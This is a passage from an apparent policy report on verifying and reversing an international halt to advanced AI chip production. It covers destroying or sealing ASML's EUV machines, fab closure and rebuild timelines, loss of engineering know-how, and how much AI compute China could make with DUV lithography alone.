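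In nine to nineteen months, one EUV machine could print enough chips to match the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which was about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

One machine would do worse than the formula suggests. It would have to print every critical layer of every wafer, so each breakdown would stop the whole line. Processors and memory also come from different fabs, often in different countries, so a state would want at least two machines and probably a few spares. The fabs would also need all their other equipment, though not on a large scale, since 48,000 processor wafers a year is only 4,000 a month.

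Like a general wafer cap, partial dismantling would therefore cut the supply of chips for phones and PCs long before it cut the supply for AI. To constrain AI, an agreement could remove practically every machine, but then miscounting by one or two would be serious. Or it could leave some machines for civilian chips and place inspectors in those fabs to check what they print, but this would involve most of the work of policing an output cap.

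### If ASML and ZEISS keep building

Suppose an agreement destroys every EUV machine but leaves the factories of ASML and ZEISS in working order. Suppose also that the agreement collapses and chipmakers want to return to the AI output of 2026. They need up to 30 machines, which ASML could build in about four months at its planned 2027 rate. The steps would then run roughly as follows:

| Step | Time | Months since the decision |
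|---|---|---|
| ASML builds the first machine | 15–22 weeks | 4–5 |
| ASML completes the other 29 | about 4 months | 8–9 |
| Engineers install and qualify them | 12 months (assumed) | 20–21 |
| Fabs turn blank wafers into finished AI chips | up to 6 months | 26–27 |

AI production would be back in a little over two years, while the rest of the leading-edge industry waited for its machines. This assumes that ASML has the parts in stock. According to Jacob, its customers now wait more than a year between order and delivery. Some of that wait is time in the queue, which would disappear in a halt. If suppliers needed all of that time, AI production would take nearly three years to return.

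By comparison, sealed machines could restart within weeks and produce AI chips about half a year later. Destroying the machines would therefore delay AI chips by roughly two more years, a modest gain for scrapping equipment worth tens of billions of euros. The same factories would also supply every customer, so the state that broke the agreement might have to compete for machines with the states it had alarmed.

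### If they close

Closing the factories would change the result far more, because a state would then have to rebuild the suppliers before it could order a machine. Industry records give some idea of how long that takes.

EUV lithography took decades to develop. ZEISS counts a 1995 workshop it held in Oberkochen with chipmakers and research institutes as an early milestone of the work in Europe. ASML's first machine for high-volume manufacturing followed 23 years later. The company kept improving it, raising the standard machine's speed from 160 to 230 wafers an hour between the last two models.

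High-NA is a better guide to what a skilled organisation can do, because ASML and ZEISS already knew how to build EUV machines when they started. Fouquet says the programme began more than ten years ago. In 2025, ASML released the first machine that met its full specification. Intel has already begun using High-NA in volume production, and Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030.

Both histories overstate the time needed for a rebuild, because the engineers would already know that EUV works, which those of the 1990s did not, and would have drawings, patents, old machines to study and at least some of the original staff. Construction times are the best evidence for the lower end of the range. ZEISS (2026) took four years to complete its first new building at Oberkochen, an office building on a site where everything else was already working. ASML expects the first phase of its new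 campus to be ready in 2029.

New factories would take about four years, the first optics another year, the first machine five months, and installing and qualifying it a year. A fab would therefore print good wafers after about six and a half years and produce AI chips after about seven. These estimates assume the state can still hire experienced people. If it can't, ten or fifteen years seems plausible, though nobody has tested that figure. If the old factories are still standing with their equipment intact, much of the first four years would be saved.

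ZEISS's measuring equipment would be particularly hard to replace. The company verifies High-NA mirrors in a vacuum chamber that measures 5 by 10 metres, has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tonnes, according to Tom's Hardware. A team that lost such a chamber would have to rebuild it before it could confirm the shape of any mirror.

The two companies are also closely tied financially. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from ZEISS's semiconductor division in 2025. The division's revenue was €5.06 billion in a financial year that ended three months earlier, so ASML probably accounts for well over four-fifths of its revenue. ASML has lent the division €1.91 billion and paid it €1.19 billion in advance. A halt that ended ASML's orders would soon endanger ZEISS's optics business unless governments supported it.

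If an agreement banned only EUV, sales of older machines could keep ASML and ZEISS in business and let them retain many of their engineers. DUV equipment and other products made up about half of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, and the company can build around 130 immersion machines a year. But both firms would gradually lose the skills specific to EUV, such as coating mirrors and running tin-plasma light sources. A later rebuild would then fall between the two-year and seven-year cases, and closer to seven the longer the ban had lasted.

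### A coating supplier in trouble

Export controls can quickly put one of ASML's roughly 5,100 suppliers in difficulty. In July 2026, China put Sindlhauser Materials, a German maker of precision parts and advanced coatings, on its export-control list along with 13 other European companies. China cited their alleged dealings with Taiwan, but the listing looked like retaliation for EU sanctions on Chinese firms accused of supplying Russia. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* (2026) reports that Sindlhauser relies almost entirely on Chinese rare earths and critical minerals. The listing also forbids third parties to pass Chinese materials on to it.

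The German and Bavarian governments helped Sindlhauser look for other suppliers and ways to recycle its materials, but by mid-October the company faced closure within months. The EU was by then discussing lifting its sanctions on a Chinese firm in exchange for China removing Sindlhauser from the list.

The case is good evidence that a small specialist can fail within a year even when two governments are trying to save it, but weaker evidence of how such a failure affects ASML. In the week the negotiations became public, ASML still expected to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026, and Fouquet said that suppliers were not holding it back. Either ASML had stocks and alternatives, or the shortage had not yet reached it.

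Under an agreed halt, suppliers would lose their orders rather than their materials, and many would lose them at once. Governments could pay the most important suppliers to stay open, but they would first have to identify them. According to Tom's Hardware, officials think China spent a year and a half gathering information on Western supply chains before it settled on Sindlhauser. China's hold on rare earths would also give it some influence over how fast others could rebuild.

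Negotiators therefore have to choose how quickly the halt could be reversed. If they expect to lift it within a few years, they would want ASML and ZEISS to keep a small EUV team at work, perhaps maintaining sealed machines, and accept that the machines could return quickly. If they want a long delay after any withdrawal, they have to let the EUV business close, which would also delay everyone's return if the halt turned out to be unnecessary.

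### How inspectors could confirm each step

EUV machines are unusually easy to keep track of because there are only a few hundred, and each is as big as a school bus. But if one or two machines are enough for a serious AI programme, the count has to be exact, so inspectors have to visit every machine rather than a sample. If one of 314 machines were missing and inspectors visited 100 chosen at random, they would have about a 32 percent chance of discovering it.

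Inspecting every machine would still be manageable. Ten teams that each checked two machines a day could visit the whole fleet in 16 working days. They would first need a complete list, which they could assemble from independent sources: ASML's shipping records, chipmakers' purchase records and customs records of machines that crossed a border. ZEISS also knows how many sets of optics it has delivered. If that total exceeded the number of listed machines plus known spares, inspectors would have a reason to look for more machines.

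A delivery freeze is the simplest step to check. ASML ships 65 EUV machines a year, or about five every four weeks, so inspectors at its factory could examine every one. They would also count the unfinished machines and watch ZEISS's two sites, where a steady flow of new EUV optics would show that someone was still building machines.

Inspectors could monitor idle machines with seals, cameras and a meter on each machine's power supply. A sealed machine would draw some electricity for its pumps and cooling, but much less than one producing EUV light. ASML's remote monitoring could alert inspectors between visits, but they would need direct access to the signals, since ASML's customers and home government would be parties to the agreement.

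Storing the machines leaves fewer sites to guard, but a crated machine is harder to check than a working one. Inspectors would have to open the crates and compare the serial numbers of the main modules with ASML's records. The optics might be the easiest parts to identify, because ZEISS measures each mirror to confirm its shape. A new measurement could show whether a stored mirror was the original, provided ZEISS kept the data and the mirror had not changed.

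Destroying the machines requires the least monitoring afterwards, but inspectors would have to agree beforehand on which parts must be destroyed and then watch the destruction. Crushing the frame would achieve little if ASML recovered the mirrors. A sensible list would begin with the optics and then cover the collectors, stages and lasers, including spares in ASML's warehouses.

Barnett and colleagues think rival states could easily verify a complete halt in advanced chip production. For EUV machines, verification is easiest if the agreement covers every one, because inspectors then do not need to check what any machine is printing. But a census based on ASML and ZEISS records would miss any machine that neither company made, such as the Chinese prototype.

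## Closing fabs and the time needed to build new ones

A chipmaker that loses its EUV machines still has its clean rooms, its other tools and the engineers who know the process. If new machines could arrive within a couple of years, it has a reason to keep all three. States that want a longer delay could close the fabs as well. Published construction dates are a fair guide to how long a replacement fab takes to build, but they are little help in estimating how long a new team needs to make the process work.

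### The case for acting on fabs

In 2012, before the current AI boom, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that global regulation of chip fabs could slow the growth of computing power. He was writing about brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, which would need enormous computing power. He argued that governments could delay it, not that they should. He also expected slower hardware to make AI designed from scratch more likely to arrive before brain emulation, so he was not proposing a way to stop AI. But frontier AI has since turned out to need huge numbers of chips, so his argument about fabs applies to it too.

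Gwern notes that few companies make advanced chips. Twenty manufacturers could produce chips at the old 130 nm node, but only five could at 22 and 20 nm. He attributes this to the cost of fabs and to experience, since factories tend to work better and more cheaply the more they have produced. He argues that even if regulation scattered production among many smaller plants, their inefficiency would raise prices and slow progress, as the regulator intended. Research could continue without fabs, but engineers could make each new chip only in small batches by hand. Computing had improved steadily for 60 years, but he points out that nobody had seriously tried to stop it and governments had often subsidised it.

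He also admits that the policy would do serious harm, writing that "any delay in economic growth also kills." More expensive processors would hurt poorer countries and makers of simple devices.

The AI researcher David Krueger made a more direct proposal in 2026, calling on states to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", meaning both AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Countries would need ways to check on each other. They might also have to watch people who had worked in the industry, in case they started again in secret, but Krueger thinks this would fall far short of mass surveillance. He thinks an agreement between the US and China might be enough to bring in other countries, and considers the US the main obstacle. He warns that the plan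 becomes less effective as chips accumulate and the technology spreads.

Both arguments hold only if fabs are few, hard to hide and slow to replace. Krueger also expects consumers to lose little, but how much they lose depends on what else the same production lines make.

Krueger doesn't specify which fabs would close, and the choice matters because chipmakers can convert production lines from one node to another. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips in Taiwan, and that its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes support each other when capacity is short. If an agreement closed only the newest fabs, TSMC would know how to convert some of the remaining ones to replace them.

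### Few companies, more countries

Advanced production is still concentrated in very few companies. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel mass-produce chips with gate-all-around transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. This design, which chipmakers adopted at around 2 nm, surrounds thin sheets of silicon with the material that switches the current. Gwern's count of manufacturers has thus fallen from twenty to five to three. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and Samsung 5.9 percent, according to 서's *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*.

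Costs have also risen much as Gwern expected. He thought a leading-edge fab might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* estimates that a 2 nm module with capacity for 20,000 wafer starts a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion, so a site with four of them would now cost at least $100 billion.

However, high costs discourage companies more than governments. Japan has committed $15 billion to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. The US has approved up to $4.7 billion for Samsung's projects in Texas. TSMC has pledged a total of $265 billion in the US, and President Trump planned to speak at the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). Once TSMC finishes the fabs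 it has announced there, about 30 percent of its capacity for chips at 2 nm and below should be in Arizona. TSMC also plans to make 3 nm chips in Japan from 2028.

Leading-edge fabs are spreading to more countries, though only a few companies run them. An agreement signed in 2030 would therefore have to close fabs in more countries than one signed now. A state that later left the agreement would also be more likely to have its own fab site and engineers who had worked there.

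Large fabs are hard to hide. Gwern cites one Intel fab with 400,000 square feet of clean rooms and another that needed 24,000 tons of steel reinforcement. TSMC's Arizona site accounts for more than 12,000 construction jobs. But a fab meant only for AI could be much smaller. By the earlier estimate, making a million two-die AI chips a year takes about 4,000 processor wafers a month. CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) puts the planned capacity of Samsung's first Texas fab at up to 50,000 wafers a month, more than twelve times as many. Inspectors should therefore not expect every new fab to resemble the huge sites now under construction.

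### How long new fabs have taken

The table gives dates as they stood in early December 2026. Future dates are the companies' plans or press reports of those plans, and a dash means no clear date is public. The last column gives the time from the start of construction to volume production, or to the start of operations where companies give only that date.

| Fab | Construction starts | Machines arrive | First wafers | Volume production | Total |
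|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan (5 nm) | Jan 2018 | early 2019 (planned) | – | spring 2020 | 2.3 years |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | Apr 2021 | Dec 2022 | Apr 2024 | late 2024 | 3.5 years |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | by Dec 2022 | second half of 2026 | – | Q3 2027 | at least 4.6 years |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | Apr 2025 | Sep 2027 | – | – | – |
| Samsung Texas, first fab (2 nm) | 2022 | by late 2026 | Dec 2026 (trial) | 2027 | about 5 years |
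| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 (18A) | Sep 2021 | – | – | 2025 | about 4 years |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 62 | Sep 2021 | Oct 2026 | – | end of 2028 (operations) | about 7 years |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | Sep 2022 | – | – | 2030–31 (operations) | 8–9 years |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido (2 nm) | Sep 2023 | Dec 2024 | Jun 2025 | Oct 2027–Mar 2028 | 4–4.5 years |

TSMC's Tainan fab is the best guide to how quickly an experienced company can build a fab. TSMC built it in a little over two years, near its own suppliers and engineers, while still finishing the process the fab would use.

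The first Arizona fab took more than a year longer. TSMC finished the building and moved in the first tools in the same year, according to Allcom's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*, so construction took well under two years. Another two years passed before volume production. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan.

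The period between installing tools and reaching volume production should be shorter the second time. Qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year after a chipmaker installs its tools, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). TSMC's plan for its second Arizona fab allows about that long.

The third Arizona fab will show how fast TSMC can build outside Taiwan. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* gives April 2025 as the construction start for the second fab, but TSMC completed that building in 2025, so the date must belong to the third. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gives September 2027 as the arrival date for the third fab's tools, which would be 29 months after construction started. Focus Taiwan (2026) had reported in January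 that installation would begin later in 2026. If Chen's date is right, TSMC will miss its two-year target by about five months.

### Which delays an emergency would remove

The slowest projects in the table are slow mainly because the companies had too few customers. Intel began Fab 52 and Fab 62 together on the same Arizona site. Fab 52 was making chips after about four years, but Fab 62 was an empty shell until October 2026, when Intel began to move in tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. The construction process doesn't explain this three-year difference between two fabs on the same site.

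Intel announced its Ohio fab in January 2022 and hoped to begin production in 2025. ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio* quotes an Intel executive who said in 2025 that the company would build more slowly but could speed up if customers wanted the chips. In WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026), the local mayor also said that Intel needed customers to keep the work moving. Because the pace depended partly on demand, the Ohio project's eight or nine years is a poor estimate of how long a determined government would need.

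Elsewhere, strong demand has sped up construction. Samsung first aimed to open its Texas fab in 2024 and fell about two years behind, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). It sped up work after winning a large order from Tesla. TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027 because American customers were pressing for chips. A government that guaranteed to buy the output, or ordered a company to build, would prevent delays caused by weak demand.

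Governments can also shorten the time spent on permits, some of which falls before the dates in the table. Intel broke ground in Ohio eight months after announcing the project, although permits were probably only part of the reason it took that long. For Samsung's second Texas fab, the city prepared its reviews and inspections months ahead, and Samsung had already laid some of the foundations while building the first fab. In an emergency, a government could let construction begin before the paperwork was complete.

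Labour would be a harder problem. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled installers when it postponed its first Arizona fab in 2023. A government could move thousands of electricians and pipefitters to one site, but could not train process engineers as quickly. Companies now use working fabs to train them. Samsung is applying production methods from South Korea in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade* reported that Intel sent new Ohio staff to Arizona, New Mexico and Oregon. If an agreement had closed every leading-edge fab, trainees would have nowhere comparable to learn.

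Companies can order equipment while they build a fab. A county official in Ohio told WVXU that tools for a fab take about two years to arrive. He isn't an industry expert, but his figure is consistent with the wait for ASML's machines.

Other steps follow a fixed order. Builders have to finish the power, water and air systems before they can test whether the clean room holds a steady temperature, pressure and humidity. The production tools go in only after that, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Engineers then have to run wafers, find faults, change settings and repeat. By the earlier rough estimate, a wafer can spend up to four months in the fab, so a team that waits for each result before starting the next experiment may get only three complete results a year. The team can run many experiments at once, and simple test structures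 come out much sooner. Rapidus had its first transistor measurements 12 days after it started its first batch, according to Converge Digest.

The fastest recorded stages give a rough lower limit on the time needed to build a fab. TSMC planned to move tools into its Tainan building after about 13 months, and Rapidus received its first EUV machine after 15. If qualification and the first increase in output then take 9 to 12 months, the total is 22 to 27 months. The Tainan fab actually took 27 months, which suggests that this is achievable, but only for a team that knows the process and can get its tools on time. Finished AI chips would follow up to six months after the fab started its first production wafers.

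A government might also save time by starting from an unfinished fab, such as Fab 62 when it stood as an empty shell. An agreement that closed working fabs but did not cover unfinished ones would leave some states with a head start of a year or more.

### Closed, emptied or demolished

"Closing" a fab can mean stopping production but leaving the tools in place, moving the tools out but keeping the building, or demolishing the whole site. The estimates below assume that experienced staff return and, where the owner has to buy new tools, that the toolmakers are still in business and deliver within one to two years.

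| State of the fab | What has to happen | Time to volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in place and maintained | Restart, checks and test wafers | Days to three months after a short stop; unknown after years |
| Building kept, tools in storage at home | Clean-room checks, refitting, qualification | Perhaps 1 to 1.5 years |
| Building kept, tools destroyed | New tools, installation, qualification | About 2 to 3 years |
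| Site demolished, tools destroyed | New building and tools in parallel, then qualification | About 2 to 3.5 years |

Accidents provide the best evidence for the first row. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its tools running again within ten hours. In March 2021, a fire stopped a clean room at Renesas's car-chip plant in Naka, Japan. Renesas resumed production there after about a month and recovered full capacity after about three months. The 2011 earthquake had closed the same plant for nearly three months. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, output took more than a month to return to near normal.

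Even a brief interruption can be expensive. In December 2010, a voltage drop cut the power at Toshiba's memory plant in Yokkaichi for 0.07 seconds, and the company expected to ship 20 percent less flash memory for the next two months. But much of that loss came from ruined wafers. In a planned closure, the owner could finish the wafers already in production and shut the tools down in sequence, so restarting should be easier than after an accident.

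Still, all these companies kept their staff and suppliers and had a strong reason to hurry. None of these cases shows what happens to a fab that stands idle for five years. Seals and pumps age, contamination builds up, and makers stop supplying parts for old tools. A state could avoid much of this by keeping its fabs in working order, at considerable expense, but those fabs could also restart in months.

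Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona is the closest case to an emptied building. Gwern notes that Intel stopped work on it in January 2014 after spending about $1 billion on construction. Intel resumed work in 2017 and had the fab running in 2020. Three years is at the slow end of the estimate for a building without tools, but Intel was not responding to an emergency.

As in the earlier rebuilding example, demolishing a fab would add little delay if its tools were already gone. If replacement tools took two years to arrive, a clean room built at Tainan's speed would be ready well before them, while one built at the speed of the third Arizona fab would delay the project by about five months. Demolition matters more when the tools survive, because a state with the tools in storage would have to wait one to two and a half years for somewhere to install them.

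The tools also cost more than the buildings. In its application for a proposed Texas fab, TSMC budgeted $14.0 billion for tools and equipment, or 62 percent of the total, and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property. One clear advantage of demolishing a fab is that inspectors can confirm from satellite images that nobody is rebuilding it, whereas an intact fab needs seals and regular visits.

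### What the team knows

Rapidus shows that a finished fab can be of little use without an experienced team. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how the company started quickly, breaking ground in September 2023 and running a working pilot line in April 2025. By July it had 2 nm transistors that worked as intended. Rapidus had Japanese government funding, new EUV machines and a process licensed from IBM.

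Rapidus then ran into trouble with SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Chipmakers test new processes with SRAM because it repeats a small circuit millions of times, which quickly exposes defects and tiny differences between transistors. Rapidus was supposed to demonstrate working SRAM cells by summer 2026 but had not done so by November, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited by Tom's Hardware. The report doesn't make clear whether single cells failed or only larger blocks. The sources also described problems with dust in the clean room. In October, Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) had described preparations for mass production as on schedule.

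Rapidus may still have much work ahead, judging by TSMC's 2 nm process. TSMC's yield on a 256-megabit SRAM test chip passed 50 percent by April 2023, 80 percent by April 2024 and 90 percent by May 2025. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2025, about two and a half years after the yield passed 50 percent. If Rapidus reached 50 percent at the end of 2026 and then needed as long as TSMC, it would start volume production in mid-2029. It could start sooner by accepting a lower yield, and the time between the two stages isn't fixed. But Rapidus has already delayed production of some chips to the year ending in March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company said potential customers now want more demanding specifications, and it still plans to make other chips by March 2028.

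TSMC's first Arizona fab was also a new building in a country where the company had no leading-edge production, yet it matched Taiwanese yields because TSMC could bring over a working process and people who had run it. The comparison is imperfect because Arizona's 4 nm process is easier than 2 nm and already worked elsewhere, but most of the difference probably comes from the experienced staff. A written recipe gives a temperature or an etching time, while an engineer who has run the process for years may recognise from a pattern of bad dies which of several hundred steps has drifted.

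Krueger says that no single TSMC employee knows how to make its chips, and that only the company as a team does. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed to reproduce them. His point also suggests that closing the company would cause more delay than closing only its buildings, provided the team dispersed.

No chipmaker has published a measure of how quickly such knowledge fades, but a simple model shows why the loss could speed up. Suppose a process depends on 100 specialities, each of which three people fully understand, and a fifth of the remaining experts leave for good each year. After n years, the expected number of specialities with no expert left is:

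100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)³

This gives about 5 specialities with nobody left who knows them after two years, 30 after five and 71 after ten. Nearly a third of the specialities are lost after five years, even though a third of the experts are still available. The numbers are invented, and good records or former colleagues could fill some of the gaps. But each lost speciality could hold up the whole process, because a wafer has to pass through every step.

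Japan may be a real example of this decline over a longer period. Its share of the world chip market fell from about half in the 1980s to less than a tenth today, and its chipmakers stopped developing leading-edge processors. It still has excellent makers of chip materials and equipment, but Rapidus's difficulties suggest that these suppliers and $15 billion don't quickly replace the missing manufacturing experience.

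An inexperienced team could add years to a rebuild. Rapidus is allowing 34 to 39 months between its first EUV machine and volume production, compared with the 9 to 12 months assumed for a team that knows its process. Using the longer period raises the estimate for rebuilding a demolished site from 2 to 3.5 years to about 4 to 5.7 years. An intact fab could take three years to restart if nobody remained who knew how to run it.

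Even those figures may be too low after a long worldwide closure, because Rapidus can hire people with recent experience and buy from suppliers that serve working fabs. But a state resuming production would be trying to restore a process it had once run, with its old records and some of the original engineers. As with ASML's EUV team, governments could pay those engineers to stay together if they wanted a quick restart, or help them find other careers if they wanted a lasting delay.

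Krueger suggests watching former staff. Gwern gives workforces of more than 38,000 at TSMC and 104,000 at Intel, though both counts are several years old. Most of those people could not restart a process on their own, so inspectors would need to track only the much smaller group who understand how the steps fit together. If several of them joined the same new company, inspectors would have reason to investigate, but any such programme would restrict people who had done nothing wrong.

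Less knowledge would be lost if fabs running older processes stayed open, because their engineers would keep practising etching, deposition and defect control. These engineers would be out of date at 2 nm but could probably revive 7 nm production much sooner, and a state in a hurry might settle for 7 nm.

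## Making advanced chips without ASML's EUV machines

A state could make 7 nm chips without waiting for EUV machines. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) date the start of TSMC's 7 nm production to 2018 and the first commercial production with EUV to 2019, so 7 nm chips were initially made with DUV machines alone. Chinese chipmakers, cut off from EUV machines, now make hundreds of thousands of AI chips with DUV. An agreement that removed every EUV machine would leave this slower route open. The more chips a state can make with DUV, the less an EUV measure adds to the time it would need to rebuild its chip production.

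### How DUV machines print fine lines

An immersion scanner can print parallel lines as close as about 80 nm apart, center to center, in a single exposure. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes chips whose finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. To print lines this close together with an immersion scanner, chipmakers use multiple patterning, which they can do in two ways.

One way to make advanced chips without EUV is to split the pattern between masks. If each of two masks carries every other line, the spacing between lines falls to about 40 nm, but the second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres or neighbouring lines will touch. The heise article *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC and Huawei apparently expose some layers up to four times.

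The other way avoids much of the alignment problem. As Notebookcheck describes it, the fab prints a fairly coarse pattern of ridges and deposits a thin film, called a spacer, over it. It etches the film back until only the parts on the sides of each ridge remain, then removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, so there are twice as many lines at half the spacing. Doing this twice, which is called self-aligned quadruple patterning, gives four times as many lines and reduces a spacing of 128 nm to 32 nm. The fab still needs further masks to cut the long lines into useful pieces.

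Each extra step can ruin a die. In a hypothetical process where 30 extra steps each spoiled 1 percent of the dies, about 74 percent (0.99³⁰) would survive them. Extra exposures also take up machine time, so the same scanners finish fewer wafers. The chips also take longer to make. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML says chips in general take six months or less.

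### SMIC's best process

SMIC uses its newest process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. SemiAnalysis took one apart and found that N+3 packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that does use EUV (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). SMIC reached this density by applying quadruple patterning to the finest wiring and using nearly every layout trick available.

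SMIC has not caught up with TSMC. The process that will make Nvidia's Rubin chips has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, twice the density of N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also finds N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The gap in energy use is wider. Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster on integer tasks than Huawei's main core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's, though core design accounts for some of the difference.

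Ahmad and Wagner think DUV could produce perhaps two more generations of chips. They sketch an "N+4" with 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm, and an "N+5" with 164 million that would move the power wiring to the back of the chip. They think each step is possible but would be slower and more expensive than the one before, with less margin for error.

Estimates of how many wafers SMIC can make differ widely. SemiAnalysis puts its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 a month at 7 and 5 nm within two years, a fivefold rise that implies a starting point of only about 20,000. The reported target for 2030 is 500,000 a month, which looks more like an ambition than a forecast, since TSMC now makes about 325,000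 at 3 nm and 5 nm combined.

SMIC doesn't publish yields. Bloomberg reported about 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. For N+3 no percentage seems to be public, although a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects significant yield problems because the wiring is so fine. A rough estimate is possible from the size of the dies. If defects fall at random over a wafer, then:

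yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, which gives a D of about 0.0026. At that D, the yield would be 12 percent for an 800 mm² die, 18 percent for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35 percent for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the newer dies smaller to improve yield.

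### Huawei's AI chips

Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much larger, because an Ascend 950 has half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output has the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share is no more than 6 percent.

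RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. With two dies per chip, that is about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate. According to ComSoc, the plan also counted dies already in stock. The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

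None of these totals measures what China could make by itself. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had obtained through a shell company, stockpiling and smuggling. Epoch AI attributes 430,000 of the 2026 chips to stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory of this older kind and another 80,000 to newly smuggled HBM. Leaving those out:

1,500,000 − 430,000 − 80,000 = 990,000 chips
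990,000 × 0.5 ≈ 500,000 H100e

China can probably make about half a million H100e a year with DUV machines and its own memory, or 1.5 percent of estimated world output for 2026. Three-quarters of those chips use a slower memory related to the kind in phones, because Chinese companies make so little HBM.

Half a million H100e could in theory repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about three weeks, but it would take longer in practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, which Chinese developers now have good reason to help improve. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, and planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. It has not published the network measurements that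 would show how well the chips work together.

### How much DUV alone could supply

Memory is holding China's output down more than lithography is. To see by how much, suppose Huawei had all the memory it wanted. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 35 percent, some 50 of them work, which is enough for 25 Ascend 950s, or about 12.5 H100e. (A wafer of H100s at 70 percent yield gives about 50 H100e, four times as much.) If SMIC used 60,000 wafers a month for nothing else, China would produce:

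60,000 × 12 × 12.5 = 9 million H100e a year

With 20,000 wafers a month and a 20 percent yield, the result is 1.7 million. With 60,000 wafers and a 50 percent yield, it is about 13 million. SemiAnalysis similarly estimates SMIC's maximum at tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, or 36 million in the example. The upper part of this range reaches the 10 million H100e a year that would keep the world's installed stock from shrinking.

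Chinese memory production will take years to catch up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year by 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei reaches 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That scenario has Chinese memory makers starting 2 million wafers a month and using 30 percent of them for HBM. SMIC would also have to meet its expansion target, because at 12.5 H100e per wafer, the processors for 15 million H100e a year would take 100,000 wafers a month.

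A state with better fabs than China's could produce more, and do so before 2030. If TSMC had to give up EUV and made a similar chip at 7 nm with a 70 percent yield, each wafer would give about 25 H100e. At 100,000 wafers a month, that would supply 30 million H100e a year, close to the world's output in 2026. The chips would use far more electricity, TSMC would have to divert the wafers from other customers, and Korean memory makers would have to use older HBM. Even so, removing EUV machines would restrict Taiwan and South Korea much less than China's experience suggests.

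### China's own machines

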